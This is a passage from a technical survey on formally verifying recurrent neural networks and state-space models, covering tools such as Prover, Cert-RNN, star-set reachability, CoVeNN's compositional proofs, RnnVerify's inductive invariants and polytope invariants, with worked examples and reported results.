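Prover was also the first verifier to certify LSTM speech classifiers, according to Ryou and colleagues. One network recognises spoken digits from recordings that average 14.7 timesteps. LP certified 70% of them against noise at −80 decibels relative to the signal, a peak of one ten-thousandth of the signal's peak. At −70 decibels, OPT certified about twice as many recordings as LP. On a harder task with 35 possible words, Prover certified 75% at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. These disturbances are all very quiet, and the digit network classifies only 83.6% of recordings correctly.

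Much of the precision in these tests depends on steps before the LSTM. Speech systems first convert the sound into frequencies, which involves squares and logarithms, and Prover also bounds these with straight lines above and below. With plain intervals for the squares and logarithms, the 70% at −80 decibels fell to 20%.

### Cert-RNN and zonotopes

In 2021, Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN*, took a different route and passed sets forward through the network. Their sets are zonotopes, which have the form

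z = a_0 + a_1 ε_1 + ... + a_N ε_N, with every ε_i in [-1, 1]

Here a_0 is the centre and the ε_i are error terms, which different neurons can share. For example, if u = 1 + ε_1 and v = ε_1, then u − v is exactly 1, whereas interval arithmetic would only bound it between −1 and 3. Applying weights and biases loses no precision. Each curved function or product adds a new error term, which covers the gap between two parallel planes. Cert-RNN computes these planes from formulas derived in advance for each case, so it doesn't have to search for them.

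Du and colleagues compared their tool with POPQORN on handwritten digits, changing one slice at a time and recording the smallest radius over all slices. These are their results for LSTMs with 32 hidden neurons:

| Timesteps | Radius, POPQORN | Radius, Cert-RNN | Minutes, POPQORN | Minutes, Cert-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 46.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 150.0 | 8.4 |
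| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 551.7 | 29.2 |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,522.8 | 91.0 |

(The paper calls the first column layers, but it also says that its two-layer model reads two slices, so the numbers most likely count timesteps, as they do in *POPQORN*.)

On LSTMs, Cert-RNN is 17 to 19 times as fast as POPQORN at every sequence length. Its radius is 23% larger at one timestep but only 4% larger at seven, so the gain from better planes largely disappears as the sequence gets longer. More of the gain remains in plain recurrent networks, where Cert-RNN's radius is 1.9 times POPQORN's at 2 timesteps and 1.4 times at 14, although Cert-RNN is slower. Du and colleagues attribute Cert-RNN's advantage to POPQORN's use of interval arithmetic, which loses the connections between variables. That explanation seems too strong, because backward substitution is designed to keep those connections.

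The tool also handled an LSTM that classifies film reviews averaging about 23 words. It certified a mean radius of 0.0080 for a change to one word's vector, the list of numbers that represents the word. The computation took 2,464 minutes, and the paper gives no POPQORN result for this network.

Changing one word or slice at a time is a weaker attack than changing several timesteps at once. *RNN-Guard* (2023) certifies networks against the stronger attack, using zonotopes with Cert-RNN's planes for tanh. It also trains networks to have small output zonotopes, which makes the networks easier to certify but lowers their accuracy on unmodified inputs.

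### Star sets for ReLU networks

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) returns to ReLU networks, where exact answers are possible. Its method does not cover LSTMs or GRUs. A star set resembles a zonotope, but its variables can also have linear constraints, so it can represent any bounded shape with flat sides and no dents. When a ReLU is undecided, the exact method splits the star in two, one for each mode. With n hidden neurons, the hidden state after T timesteps can require up to 2^(Tn) stars.

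The actual number of stars varies widely between inputs. Tran and colleagues tested a small speaker recognition network on 25 fixed inputs, allowing each value to change by up to 0.01 at every timestep. For one input, the number of stars grew from 3 after 5 timesteps to 34 after 10, 377 after 15 and 4,181 after 20, and the running time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. Several other inputs had a single star throughout. On average, the exact method was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 timesteps.

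The approximate version keeps a single star. It replaces each undecided ReLU with a triangle, the region that the MILP constraints from the previous section describe if δ may be any number between 0 and 1. To draw the triangle, it needs the range of the ReLU's input, which it can find with linear programs or estimate quickly. Tran and colleagues compared both options with RnnVerify, the invariant-based tool of Jacoby and colleagues. These are the numbers of inputs proved robust, out of 25, for a network with two recurrent layers of four neurons each:

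| Timesteps | RnnVerify | Stars, linear programs | Stars, quick estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 (0.07 s) | 22 (0.02 s) |
| 10 | 8 | 25 (4.17 s) | 14 (0.05 s) |
| 15 | 8 | 25 (69.8 s) | 13 (0.14 s) |
| 20 | 8 | 21 (509 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |

Precise ranges keep the error small for longer, but the time needed to compute them increases steeply. Tran and colleagues say their method avoids unrolling, which is true in that it never builds the large network. However, each timestep adds one variable to the star for each input value, so longer sequences still require larger linear programs.

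Over six networks and all lengths from 2 to 20 timesteps, the star method with linear programs proved 2,463 of 2,850 queries, and RnnVerify proved 2,191. RnnVerify's count may be too high. For the small network at 20 timesteps, it reported that all 25 inputs were robust, while the exact star method found counterexamples for 12 of them. RnnVerify still reported robustness for all 25 when Tran and colleagues allowed changes of up to 1 instead of 0.01. Either one of the tools is wrong or they were not checking the same query.

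### State-space models and work since 2025

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes sets exactly for plain recurrent networks. It uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some variables can take only two values, so one set can describe both modes of a ReLU without splitting.

Newer sequence models often use a state-space layer in place of an LSTM. Its basic update is

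h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

If the matrices A_t and B_t are fixed, this update is linear, and zonotopes or backward substitution can follow it without loss of precision. In a selective state-space model such as Mamba, introduced in 2023, the matrices depend on the input. The term A_t h_(t-1) then multiplies a stored value by an input-dependent factor, much as the forget gate multiplies the cell state in an LSTM. Bounding the product with planes should work here too, but the error can build up in the same way, and people use these models on very long sequences.

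One alternative is a bound that does not depend on the number of timesteps. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) bounds the effect of perturbations at every sequence length. In the error model above, if every timestep shrinks an existing disturbance by a factor ρ below 1 and adds at most δ, the disturbance can never exceed δ/(1 − ρ). Such a bound proves a classifier robust only if the resulting change in the output is smaller than the margin by which the correct label wins.

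Training can encourage this kind of stability, but a stable core does not guarantee a more robust network. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) tests a training penalty on a forecasting network built around Mamba. With corrupted inputs, the penalty reduced the average violation of a stability condition from 0.023 to 0.005, and the violation fell in all 35 comparisons. The forecasts did not become more accurate. The paper attributes this to the layers around the Mamba core absorbing much of the disturbance, so a certificate for the forecast would have to cover those layers too.

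## Splitting the proof at timesteps

A verifier can divide an unrolled network into pieces, prove a contract for each piece and combine the contracts. The pieces may be small enough for an exact solver even when the whole network is not. The difficulty is then to describe the values that pass between the pieces well enough for the proof to work.

### What passes from one copy to the next

A cut is a set of values through which all information passes from one part of a computation graph to the next. Unrolling creates a cut after every timestep, because the copy of the network for timestep t+1 receives only its own input x_(t+1) and the hidden state h_t. If two input sequences lead to the same h_t, the same later inputs will produce the same later outputs.

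For an LSTM, the cut must also include the cell state c_t, so a layer with n hidden neurons passes on 2n values. Cutting in the middle of a timestep is possible but gives a wider cut. For example, just after the cell computes its gates, the rest of the timestep still needs the four vectors f, i, o and g and the old cell state, which makes 5n values. In a network with several recurrent layers, the states of all the layers cross the cut. If the network controls something, the state of the environment crosses it too.

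The layered constructions of Akintunde and colleagues also carry later inputs across the cut. These inputs don't depend on what the earlier copies compute, so the proof can omit them at the cut and introduce each one at its own timestep.

### The sequential rule

For two components N1 and N2, where N2 takes the output of N1 as its input, the rule is:

from (A, N1, I) and (I, N2, G), infer (A, N2 after N1, G)

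If an input satisfies A, then by the first triple the output of N1 satisfies I. This output is the input of N2, so by the second triple the final output satisfies G.

For a recurrent network, we choose a condition A_t on the hidden state at each timestep and check that

A_t and the constraint on x_(t+1) imply A_(t+1)

We also check that the initial state satisfies A_0 and that the last condition implies the property. Then, for any allowed input sequence, the initial state satisfies A_0, so h_1 satisfies A_1, so h_2 satisfies A_2, and so on to the last timestep.

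For the toy neuron h_t = max(0, h_(t-1) + x_t), with inputs in [-3, 3], we can use the condition 0 ≤ h_t ≤ 3t. Each of the five checks involves a single ReLU with two modes, so there are at most 10 cases instead of 2^5 = 32. The difference is much larger for the network with 16 hidden neurons and eight timesteps, which has up to 2^128 combinations of modes when unrolled but at most 2^16 in a single timestep. If every condition consists of a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, each timestep has 32 bounds to prove, for a total of at most 8 × 32 × 2^16 = 2^24 cases, or about 17 million.

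The conditions do not have to be exact. To prove that h_5 stays below 16, we can use h_4 ≤ b for any b with 12 ≤ b < 13. A smaller b makes the condition false, because four inputs of 3 bring the state to 12. A b of 13 or more makes it too weak, because another input of 3 could bring the state to 16. In a large network, the hard part is finding conditions that are both true and strong enough.

In principle the rule can prove any true property, since A_t can be the exact set of reachable states. But exact sets can be extremely complicated, and if A_t is an over-approximation, a failed check does not disprove the property. For example, with h_4 ≤ 14 the last check fails at h_4 = 14 and x_5 = 3, although no allowed sequence brings the neuron to 14 in four steps.

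The number of checks still grows with the number of timesteps unless the same condition works at every cut, a case the next section covers.

### Input constraints that link several timesteps

The timestep rule treats each input separately, so it ignores any constraint on several inputs together. Robustness queries often include such a constraint, for example a limit on the total change to a recording.

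Suppose the toy neuron's five inputs must also satisfy |x_1| + ... + |x_5| ≤ 4. Then h_5 can be at most 4, because each step raises the state by no more than |x_t|. A proof that uses only the interval [-3, 3] at each step still gives a bound of 15, which is valid but far too loose.

The remedy is to carry the unspent budget as an extra state variable b_t. It starts at b_0 = 4 and decreases by |x_(t+1)| at each step, and the inputs may never make it negative. But separate bounds for h and b are not enough. After one step, h_1 lies in [0, 3] and b_1 in [1, 4]. These bounds allow the impossible state h_1 = 3, b_1 = 4, where the whole budget is left, and a second input of 3 would then bring the neuron to 6.

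The condition has to link the two variables:

h_t + b_t ≤ 4, with b_t ≥ 0

The sum h + b is at most 4 at the start. An input x raises h by at most |x| and lowers b by exactly |x|, so the sum never increases. After five steps, b_5 is still at least 0, so h_5 is at most 4.

An unknown quantity that stays the same throughout the sequence, such as a constant sensor error, must also be part of the state. Otherwise, the proof allows it to take a new value at every timestep.

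### How CoVeNN finds the conditions

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Duong, Shriver, Nguyen and Dwyer, presents CoVeNN, a tool that automates the sequential rule. CoVeNN splits a feed-forward network into pieces and checks each piece with an existing verifier, either α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT.

The main reason to split the proof is limited memory. Both verifiers run on a graphics card, which had 24 GB of memory in these tests. On image classifiers built from blocks of layers, both verifiers could handle up to 9 blocks, but with 12 or more they ran out of memory on all ten test properties.

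CoVeNN follows four preferences when it chooses cuts:

- It cuts between layers, because existing verifiers expect whole layers.
- It looks for narrow cuts, so that the condition describes few values.
- It cuts late in the network, which according to Duong and colleagues makes the computed condition more precise.
- It makes each piece as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are few pieces.

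The tool then computes bounds for all the values at each cut, one piece after another. If these coarse bounds prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it tries to tighten them in up to four rounds.

In each round, CoVeNN first searches for inputs that make each value at the cut as large or as small as possible. The search can miss the true extremes, so these sampled bounds are usually too tight. The tool then picks a bound a third or half of the way between the sampled bound and the coarse one, and passes it to the verifier to prove. To save time, it does this only for a fixed number of neurons, those with the widest intervals.

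A failed guess can still yield a useful bound. Suppose the guess is v ≤ 3, but the verifier can only show that 3 − v is at least −1. This proves v ≤ 4, so CoVeNN uses that bound instead. If the verifier shows that 3 − v is at least 0.5, the bound tightens to v ≤ 2.5.

The paper illustrates this with a small network whose inputs satisfy −2 ≤ x_1 ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x_2 ≤ 1. The property is that the first output, y_1, is always larger than the second, y_2. Two values, u and v, cross the cut:

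| Condition at the cut | Range of u | Range of v | Does the first piece guarantee it? | Does it imply y_1 > y_2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse bounds | [-5, 5] | [-10, 10] | yes | not proved |
| Sampled bounds | [-2, 2] | [-4, 4] | no | yes |
| Guess between them | [-3, 3] | [-5, 5] | not proved | yes |
| Repaired guess | [-4, 4] | [-7, 7] | yes | yes |

Only the last row has a yes in both columns, and it completes the proof. The sampled bounds and the guess imply the property because they lie inside the repaired box, but this is no help as long as the first piece might leave them. (The numbers are only illustrative. Moving a third of the way from the sampled to the coarse bounds would give [-6, 6] for v.)

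### What CoVeNN proved

The tests used four image classifiers of the kind described above and three autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Duong and colleagues generated 20 robustness properties for each network, 140 in total, and allowed an hour for each. These are the numbers of properties proved, with NeuralSAT as the verifier inside CoVeNN:

| Network | Layers | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
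|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 |

For the smallest classifier, CoVeNN did not cut the network and proved exactly what NeuralSAT proves alone. Verifiers that work on the whole network could not handle the three larger classifiers, but CoVeNN produced 31 proofs for them by cutting alone. Refinement added 41 proofs for the autoencoders and 9 for the classifier with 18 blocks, but none for the classifiers with 12 and 36 blocks.

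With α,β-CROWN as its internal verifier instead of NeuralSAT, CoVeNN proved 59 properties. Most of the gap comes from the basic and wide autoencoders, which contain a type of layer that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support. With 64 neurons refined per round, the total was 83, and with 256 it was 91 or 92, because the extra checks used up the time. Choosing between a third and half of the way changed the total by about one.

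All seven networks are feed-forward. The submitted version restricts the method to acyclic graphs. An unrolled recurrent network is acyclic, so the method should apply to one, but Duong and colleagues did not test this. They do not mention recurrent networks in the published abstract or their conference slides.

In an unrolled network, the cuts between timesteps all have the same width, so preferring narrow cuts does not help choose among them. There could also be dozens of cuts. CoVeNN never used more than three pieces in these tests, so the results give little indication of how much precision a proof would lose over that many cuts.

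### A cut at every timestep

Bound Propagation through Time, the method that Hosseini and colleagues use to simplify their MILP, cuts the proof after every timestep. It starts with a box around the initial states of the environment and the network. It passes this box through one timestep with an ordinary bound propagation method, draws a new box around the result and repeats. Each box is the condition A_t for its timestep. The method needs one pass per timestep, so its running time grows linearly with the length of the sequence.

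If the last box satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If not, the method usually returns "unknown". On the Lunar Lander task, it settled 7 of 30 queries without the MILP, all within the first three timesteps. On two other control tasks, where the properties had no time limit, it settled none of the 24 queries.

The proof can lose precision inside a timestep or at the cut. In Hosseini and colleagues' example, z_t = ReLU(z_(t-1) + y_1 − y_2), all of the loss occurs inside the timestep, because intervals don't track how y_1 and y_2 are related. The cut loses no precision because only the single number z crosses it, and an interval can describe z = 0 exactly.

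A more precise method within each timestep would give a tighter bound. If we enclose y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1) between straight lines, as in the previous section, we can show that z rises by at most 0.5 per timestep. After three timesteps the bound is 1.5, which proves that z is at most 2. An exact solver applied to one timestep at a time would show that z never rises.

With plain intervals, splitting the proof at every timestep doesn't change the result, because interval analysis already discards the relationships between neurons' values after every layer. With linear bounds, a split discards relationships that the method could otherwise have kept.

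### How a rotating state outgrows its box

The opposite case is a state for which every timestep is easy and all the error comes from the cuts. Let the state consist of two numbers, p and q, which rotate by 45 degrees at every step:

p_(t+1) = (p_t − q_t) / √2
q_(t+1) = (p_t + q_t) / √2

A state-space layer with fixed matrices can compute exactly this. Suppose p and q both start between −1 and 1, so the set of possible states is a square. After one step, the square stands on one of its corners, and both p and q range from −1.41 to 1.41. The smallest box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square and has twice its area.

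If the verifier now continues from that box, the next step turns the whole box, and the new box around it is wider by another factor of √2. These are the ranges of p:

| Steps | True range of p | Range with a new box at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −1.41 to 1.41 | −1.41 to 1.41 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 4 | −1 to 1 | −4 to 4 |
| 8 | −1 to 1 | −16 to 16 |

After eight steps the state has rotated 360 degrees, so the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Each box is already the tightest around the set it has to contain, so even an exact solver inside each timestep would not help.

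Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect, and it can make a stable system look unstable. If the state also shrinks by 20% at every step, then after eight steps the true set is about 0.17 times its starting width, while the box is 2.7 times its starting width.

### Fewer cuts, in better places

One remedy is to cut less often. In the rotation example, two steps turn the square by 90 degrees, which maps it onto itself. A verifier that analyses two steps at a time therefore loses no precision, however long the sequence is. The position of a cut also matters. Over eight steps, a single cut after the first step doubles the final width, while one after the second step does not change it.

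In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) compared cutting at every step with not cutting at all. They proved that a cut can never tighten the final bounds if the verifier describes each operation in the network by its own constraints, with no auxiliary variables shared between operations. This large class of verifiers includes exact MILP solvers, linear programs with a triangle relaxation of each ReLU, and backward substitution.

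Cutting the proof can enlarge the range of possible outputs but never shrink it, because every solution of the undivided problem is also a solution of the divided one. Without a cut, one set of values has to satisfy the constraints of every timestep at once. With a cut, the second part can start from any state that satisfies the bounds at the cut, and different bounds may come from different runs of the first part. In the rotation example, p = 1.41 after one step requires the starting point (1, −1), and q = 1.41 requires (1, 1). No single run reaches the corner where both are 1.41, but the box contains that corner, so the second part can start there.

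The result does not hold for every verifier. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample with forward linear bound propagation, which carries straight-line bounds from the inputs towards the output instead of substituting backwards from the query. They trained a ReLU network to imitate an oscillator and bounded its state over two steps. Cutting between the steps tightened the bounds from forward propagation, although on the same network it loosened those from backward substitution, as the theorem predicts. The theorem also assumes that the disturbance at each timestep comes from its own set, so it does not cover a disturbance budget shared across timesteps unless that budget is part of the state.

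So for verifiers in the class, the reason to split the proof is to save time and memory. A network with 16 hidden neurons has up to 2^16 combinations of modes over one timestep and up to 2^32 over two. CoVeNN tries to use the largest pieces that the verifier can handle, which is a sensible compromise and should also work for timesteps.

### Richer sets and refinement

Another remedy is to keep cutting but describe the states at each cut more precisely. A zonotope can represent the rotating square exactly. The square starts as p = ε_1 and q = ε_2, where both error terms lie between −1 and 1. After one step it is p = (ε_1 − ε_2)/√2 and q = (ε_1 + ε_2)/√2, and after eight steps it is p = ε_1 and q = ε_2 again. We can read the zonotope and star-set methods of the previous section as sequential proofs that use a zonotope or star set as the condition at every timestep.

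A verifier that accepts only boxes can also start from a zonotope. We add a linear layer in front of the piece to compute the state from the error terms, which form a box. However, error terms accumulate from timestep to timestep unless the verifier occasionally simplifies the zonotope, and each simplification can lose precision.

Adding a few inequalities to the box is sometimes enough. For the rotation, bounds on p + q and p − q in addition to those on p and q keep the set exact at every step. But this works because the rotation is by 45 degrees, and the same bounds would not keep the set exact for a rotation by 30 degrees. Larger networks also need many more inequalities. With 32 hidden neurons, bounding the sum and difference of every pair adds 1,984 inequalities to the 64 that define the box.

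CoVeNN-style refinement helps when the bounds at a cut are looser than necessary. In the example from Hosseini and colleagues, the coarse bound after the first timestep is z_1 ≤ 1, but sampling finds no value above 0. The next guess is a third of the way from 0 to 1, so z_1 ≤ 1/3. An exact solver, which handles only one timestep, finds that 1/3 − z_1 is always at least 1/3, so the bound tightens to z_1 ≤ 0. After the same procedure at the second cut, even plain intervals give z_3 ≤ 1, which proves the property. This refinement doesn't help with the rotating state, because the boxes are already as small as boxes can be.

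A failed check can also show which bound to tighten. When the toy neuron's last check fails at h_4 = 14, a query about the first four timesteps shows that this state is unreachable, so the bound on h_4 must be lowered. If the state had been reachable, the inputs leading to it, followed by x_5 = 3, would have been a real counterexample. CoVeNN does not yet use counterexamples this way, but Duong and colleagues plan to add this.

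## Invariants that hold at every timestep

In the previous section, we bounded the toy neuron h_t = max(0, h_(t-1) + x_t), with inputs in [-3, 3], by checking the condition 0 ≤ h_t ≤ 3t at each of five timesteps. These checks differ only in the value of t, so we can replace them with a single check that leaves t as a variable. The proof then stays the same size however long the sequence is.

### Induction over time

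An inductive invariant is a condition on the hidden state that holds at the start and that every timestep preserves. To prove a property with an invariant, we check three things:

- The initial state satisfies the invariant.
- If the old state satisfies it and the input is allowed, the new state satisfies it too.
- Every state that satisfies the invariant has the property.

Consider a neuron that forgets half of its state at every step:

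h_t = max(0, 0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t), with h_0 = 0 and x_t in [-3, 3]

The condition 0 ≤ h ≤ 6 is an invariant, because the state starts at 0 and a step from 6 leads to at most 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. So this leaky neuron stays below 16 forever, and proving this only requires checking one timestep.

Enough inputs of 3 push the toy neuron's value past any fixed bound, so its invariant has to depend on the timestep.

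### The snapshot network

RnnVerify, a tool by Jacoby and colleagues, turns these checks into queries for an ordinary feed-forward verifier. It builds a snapshot network, a single copy of the recurrent network at an unspecified timestep t. The value m that a neuron has stored from the previous timestep becomes an input, and so does t, which isn't connected to any neuron and appears only in the constraints. The snapshot network is therefore only one neuron larger than the original.

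For the toy neuron, the snapshot network computes h = max(0, m + x), and the invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1). It holds at the start, because at t = 1 the stored value and the bound are both 0. The verifier then answers two queries:

| Query | Assumptions | To prove |
|---|---|---|
| Is the invariant preserved? | −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, t ≥ 1, m ≤ 3(t − 1) | h ≤ 3t |
| Does it imply the property? | −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, 1 ≤ t ≤ 5, m ≤ 3(t − 1) | h < 16 |

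The bound in the first query is 3t because h becomes the stored value at timestep t + 1. The bound holds because m + x is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. In the second query, m is at most 12, so h is at most 15. Each query contains one ReLU, compared with five in the unrolled network.

The method is sound but incomplete. A counterexample to the second query may use a stored value that the real network never reaches. The verifier also treats t as a real number, so it has to cover impossible times such as t = 2.5.

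In the basic version, the constraints on inputs and outputs must be the same at every timestep. An extension allows constraints that change linearly with time, such as 4t ≤ x_t ≤ 5t, and properties that concern a single timestep. Jacoby and colleagues cover only plain recurrent networks and leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

### Searching for the coefficient

Someone still has to find the invariant. No algorithm can do this for every system, so RnnVerify only looks for invariants of the form

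α_l (t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α_u (t − 1)

This is called a linear template, and the tool has to find the two coefficients. With a single neuron it can use binary search. If the invariant is not preserved, the bound is too tight and the coefficient has to go up. If the invariant is preserved but does not imply the property, the bound is too loose and the coefficient has to come down. For the toy neuron's upper bound, a search between −10 and 10 goes like this:

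| α_u | Preserved? | Bound on h at t = 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | | too tight |
| 5 | yes | 23 | too loose |
| 2.5 | no | | too tight |
| 3.75 | yes | 18 | too loose |
| 3.125 | yes | 15.5 | property proved |

Any coefficient from 3 up to, but not including, 3.25 would have worked.

### When loosening one bound breaks another

The search is harder when several neurons read each other's stored values. Jacoby and colleagues give an example with two:

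a_t = max(0, a_(t-1) + b_(t-1) − x_t)
b_t = max(0, −a_(t-1) + b_(t-1) + x_t)

Both a and b start at 0, the inputs lie in [-3, 3], and the sequence has three timesteps. Suppose we try the bounds a_t ≤ 8t and b_t ≤ 0. The bound on a passes its check, because a_t is at most 8(t − 1) + 0 + 3, which is less than 8t. The bound on b fails, because a first input of 3 gives b_1 = 3.

We can repair it by loosening it to b_t ≤ 3t, but the proof for a relied on b being 0. At the third timestep, the bounds on the old values are now 16 and 6, so all we can show is a_3 ≤ 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, and the bound was 24. Loosening the bound on a to 9t makes both checks succeed. (The paper loosens the bound on b to 2t and says that this already breaks the bound on a. By its own formulas, that happens only from the fourth timestep, and 2t is too small for b anyway.)

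The final bound is a_3 ≤ 27, although the true maximum is 9. The bound gets looser with longer sequences. For 20 timesteps, the coefficient for a would have to be at least 60.

Adjusting one coefficient at a time can take many rounds, so RnnVerify solves for all of a layer's coefficients together. It encodes the conditions on them as a MILP that minimizes the overall looseness of the bounds. The MILP must cover every timestep, but only for one layer, and Jacoby and colleagues report that solving it was never the bottleneck. If the resulting invariant is too weak, RnnVerify requires slightly tighter coefficients and solves the MILP again. The feed-forward verifier still checks every candidate.

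Each check assumes the bounds on both old values and proves a bound on one new value. The next section explains when this mutual dependence is sound.

### True bounds that induction cannot prove

A bound can be true without being inductive. In another of the paper's examples, the toy neuron feeds a second neuron that adds up its values:

g_t = max(0, g_(t-1) + h_t)

The property to verify is that g stays below 60 for five timesteps. Since h_t is at most 3t, g_t is at most 3 + 6 + ... + 3t, which never exceeds 9t in the first five timesteps. The paper therefore proposes g_t ≤ 9t as the invariant.

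This bound is true but fails the preservation check. At the fourth timestep, the assumptions allow g_3 = 27 and h_4 = 12, which gives g_4 = 39 and exceeds the bound of 36. The check fails because the query doesn't include the fact that g_3 never exceeds 18.

The smallest coefficient that works for the first four timesteps is 12. The last step then gives g_5 ≤ 48 + 15 = 63, which is too weak to prove the property, although the true maximum is 45. The quadratic bound 3t(t + 1)/2 is exact and inductive, but Jacoby and colleagues chose linear templates because most feed-forward verifiers readily accept linear constraints.

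### What RnnVerify proved

The main experiment used six speaker recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, most of them in ordinary layers. Each network has only one or two recurrent layers of two to eight neurons. The experiment tested each network on 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20 timesteps, for a total of 2,850 queries. Each query checked whether the second-best label could overtake the original one if every input value could change by up to 0.01 at each timestep. A proof does not rule out a third label overtaking the original.

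RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the queries, or 67%, and the other 931 were inconclusive. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest 5,701 seconds. These are the numbers of proofs out of 25 at four lengths:

| Neurons in the recurrent layers | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
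| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two smallest networks account for half of all the proofs. With eight neurons in one layer, the method works at two timesteps but rarely by four. Eight neurons is very small for a recurrent layer in practice, so the overall figure of 67% is weak evidence of how the method performs on larger networks.

The comparison with unrolling used a separate, smaller network, because the unrolling tool RNSVerify could not accept the others. Both tools proved every query up to 20 timesteps, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the number of timesteps. The gap was widest on the 180-timestep query described earlier, which RnnVerify answered in seconds and RNSVerify could not finish in a day. So the time needed for an invariant proof hardly depends on the number of timesteps, but the team did not test whether the bounds stay useful over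 180 timesteps in larger networks. The conflict with the star-set results of Tran and colleagues also casts some doubt on RnnVerify's answers.

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline with length to the shape of the template. The bounds keep growing with t, while the neurons' values usually level off. For example, the leaky neuron's state can reach 3 after one step, so the coefficient of t has to be at least 3. The bound after 20 steps is therefore at least 60, although the state never exceeds 6. A template with a constant term would have included the exact bound.

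### Polytopes as invariants

An invariant that does not mention time must enclose every state the network can reach, and separate bounds for each neuron sometimes cannot do this. No box is an invariant for the rotating state of the previous section, because the box has to widen at every step. A shape that also bounds p + q and p − q can be an invariant. The octagon |p| ≤ √2, |q| ≤ √2, |p + q| ≤ 2, |p − q| ≤ 2 contains the starting square, and a 45-degree rotation maps it onto itself.

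A shape like this, defined by finitely many linear inequalities, is called a polytope. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, search for polytope invariants automatically. They start with a polytope of possible states and compute where one timestep takes it. If the result lies inside the polytope, the polytope is an invariant. Otherwise, they move each side outwards just far enough to include the new states and try again. If the polytope grows into the unsafe region, they discard it, compute one timestep exactly and restart the search from the result.

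The search may never finish. For the leaky neuron, it would produce the intervals [0, 3], [0, 4.5], [0, 5.25] and so on, which approach [0, 6] without reaching it. Widening, a standard remedy from program analysis, enlarges the set by more than necessary. If it enlarges the set to [0, 7], for example, the next step gives [0, 6.5], which lies inside [0, 7], so [0, 7] is an invariant. Zhang and colleagues avoided the standard form of widening because it can make the sets too coarse.

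The network models a decision experiment from neuroscience. Dots drift across a screen, mostly left or mostly right, and the network has to report the direction. It has seven state neurons and runs for 110 timesteps: 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the answer. The input constraint stays the same within each phase, so each of the last two phases can have its own invariant.

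One property was that the network answers correctly whenever all the evidence points the same way. The team checked it for 30 ranges of evidence, with a limit of 100 minutes each:

| Method | Ranges settled |
|---|---|
| Exact polytopes with interval bounds | 23 |
| The same, with merging and refinement | 25 |
| The same, with invariants | 27 |
| NNV, exact star sets | 19 |
| NNV, approximate star sets | 25 |

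Invariants helped in the cases where the number of polytopes grew very quickly, because the tool can stop following a polytope once a safe invariant contains it. They did not help with the three remaining ranges, where the polytopes grew to about 100,000 sides within 15 timesteps. NNV settled each of these ranges in half a second.

A harder property to verify was that one strong burst of contrary evidence does not change the answer. The invariant method settled 23 of 48 cases, and exact star sets settled 29.

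### Controllers with no stopping time

For a controller, the invariant has to cover the environment as well as the network. Hosseini and Lomuscio propose a method for proving that a condition C on the environment always holds, using C itself as the invariant. The algorithm computes the set of all actions the network could ever take while C holds. It then checks that these actions, applied to states that satisfy C, always lead to states that satisfy C.

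The argument is sound if the set of actions contains every possible one, but the check as written is very strict because it combines every state in C with every action, including actions the network would never choose in that state. Suppose C contains the states where a cart is between −1 and 1, and the controller pushes the cart back whenever it nears an edge. The check still fails, because a push to the right is a possible action and would take a cart at 1 out of C. The paper has no experiments that would show how often this matters.

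Hosseini and colleagues keep the states and actions linked and run two searches for an invariant in parallel. The first starts from the initial states and collects reachable states step by step until a step adds no new ones. The second starts from all conceivable states and applies the timestep repeatedly until every remaining state is safe. If the second search takes k steps, it proves safety from step k onwards, and the first search covers the earlier steps.

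For the leaky neuron, the first search never finishes, for the reason given above, but the second does. If the state starts anywhere from 0 to 100, its upper bound falls to 53, 29.5, 17.75 and then 11.875, so the state is below 16 from the fourth step onwards.

The team tested this on Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole. The property was that the pole's angle never exceeds ε and the cart never moves more than 1 unit from the centre. They tried three controllers and four values of ε:

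- For a controller with one layer of 16 neurons, the tool found violations within two steps for every ε, in under 3 seconds.
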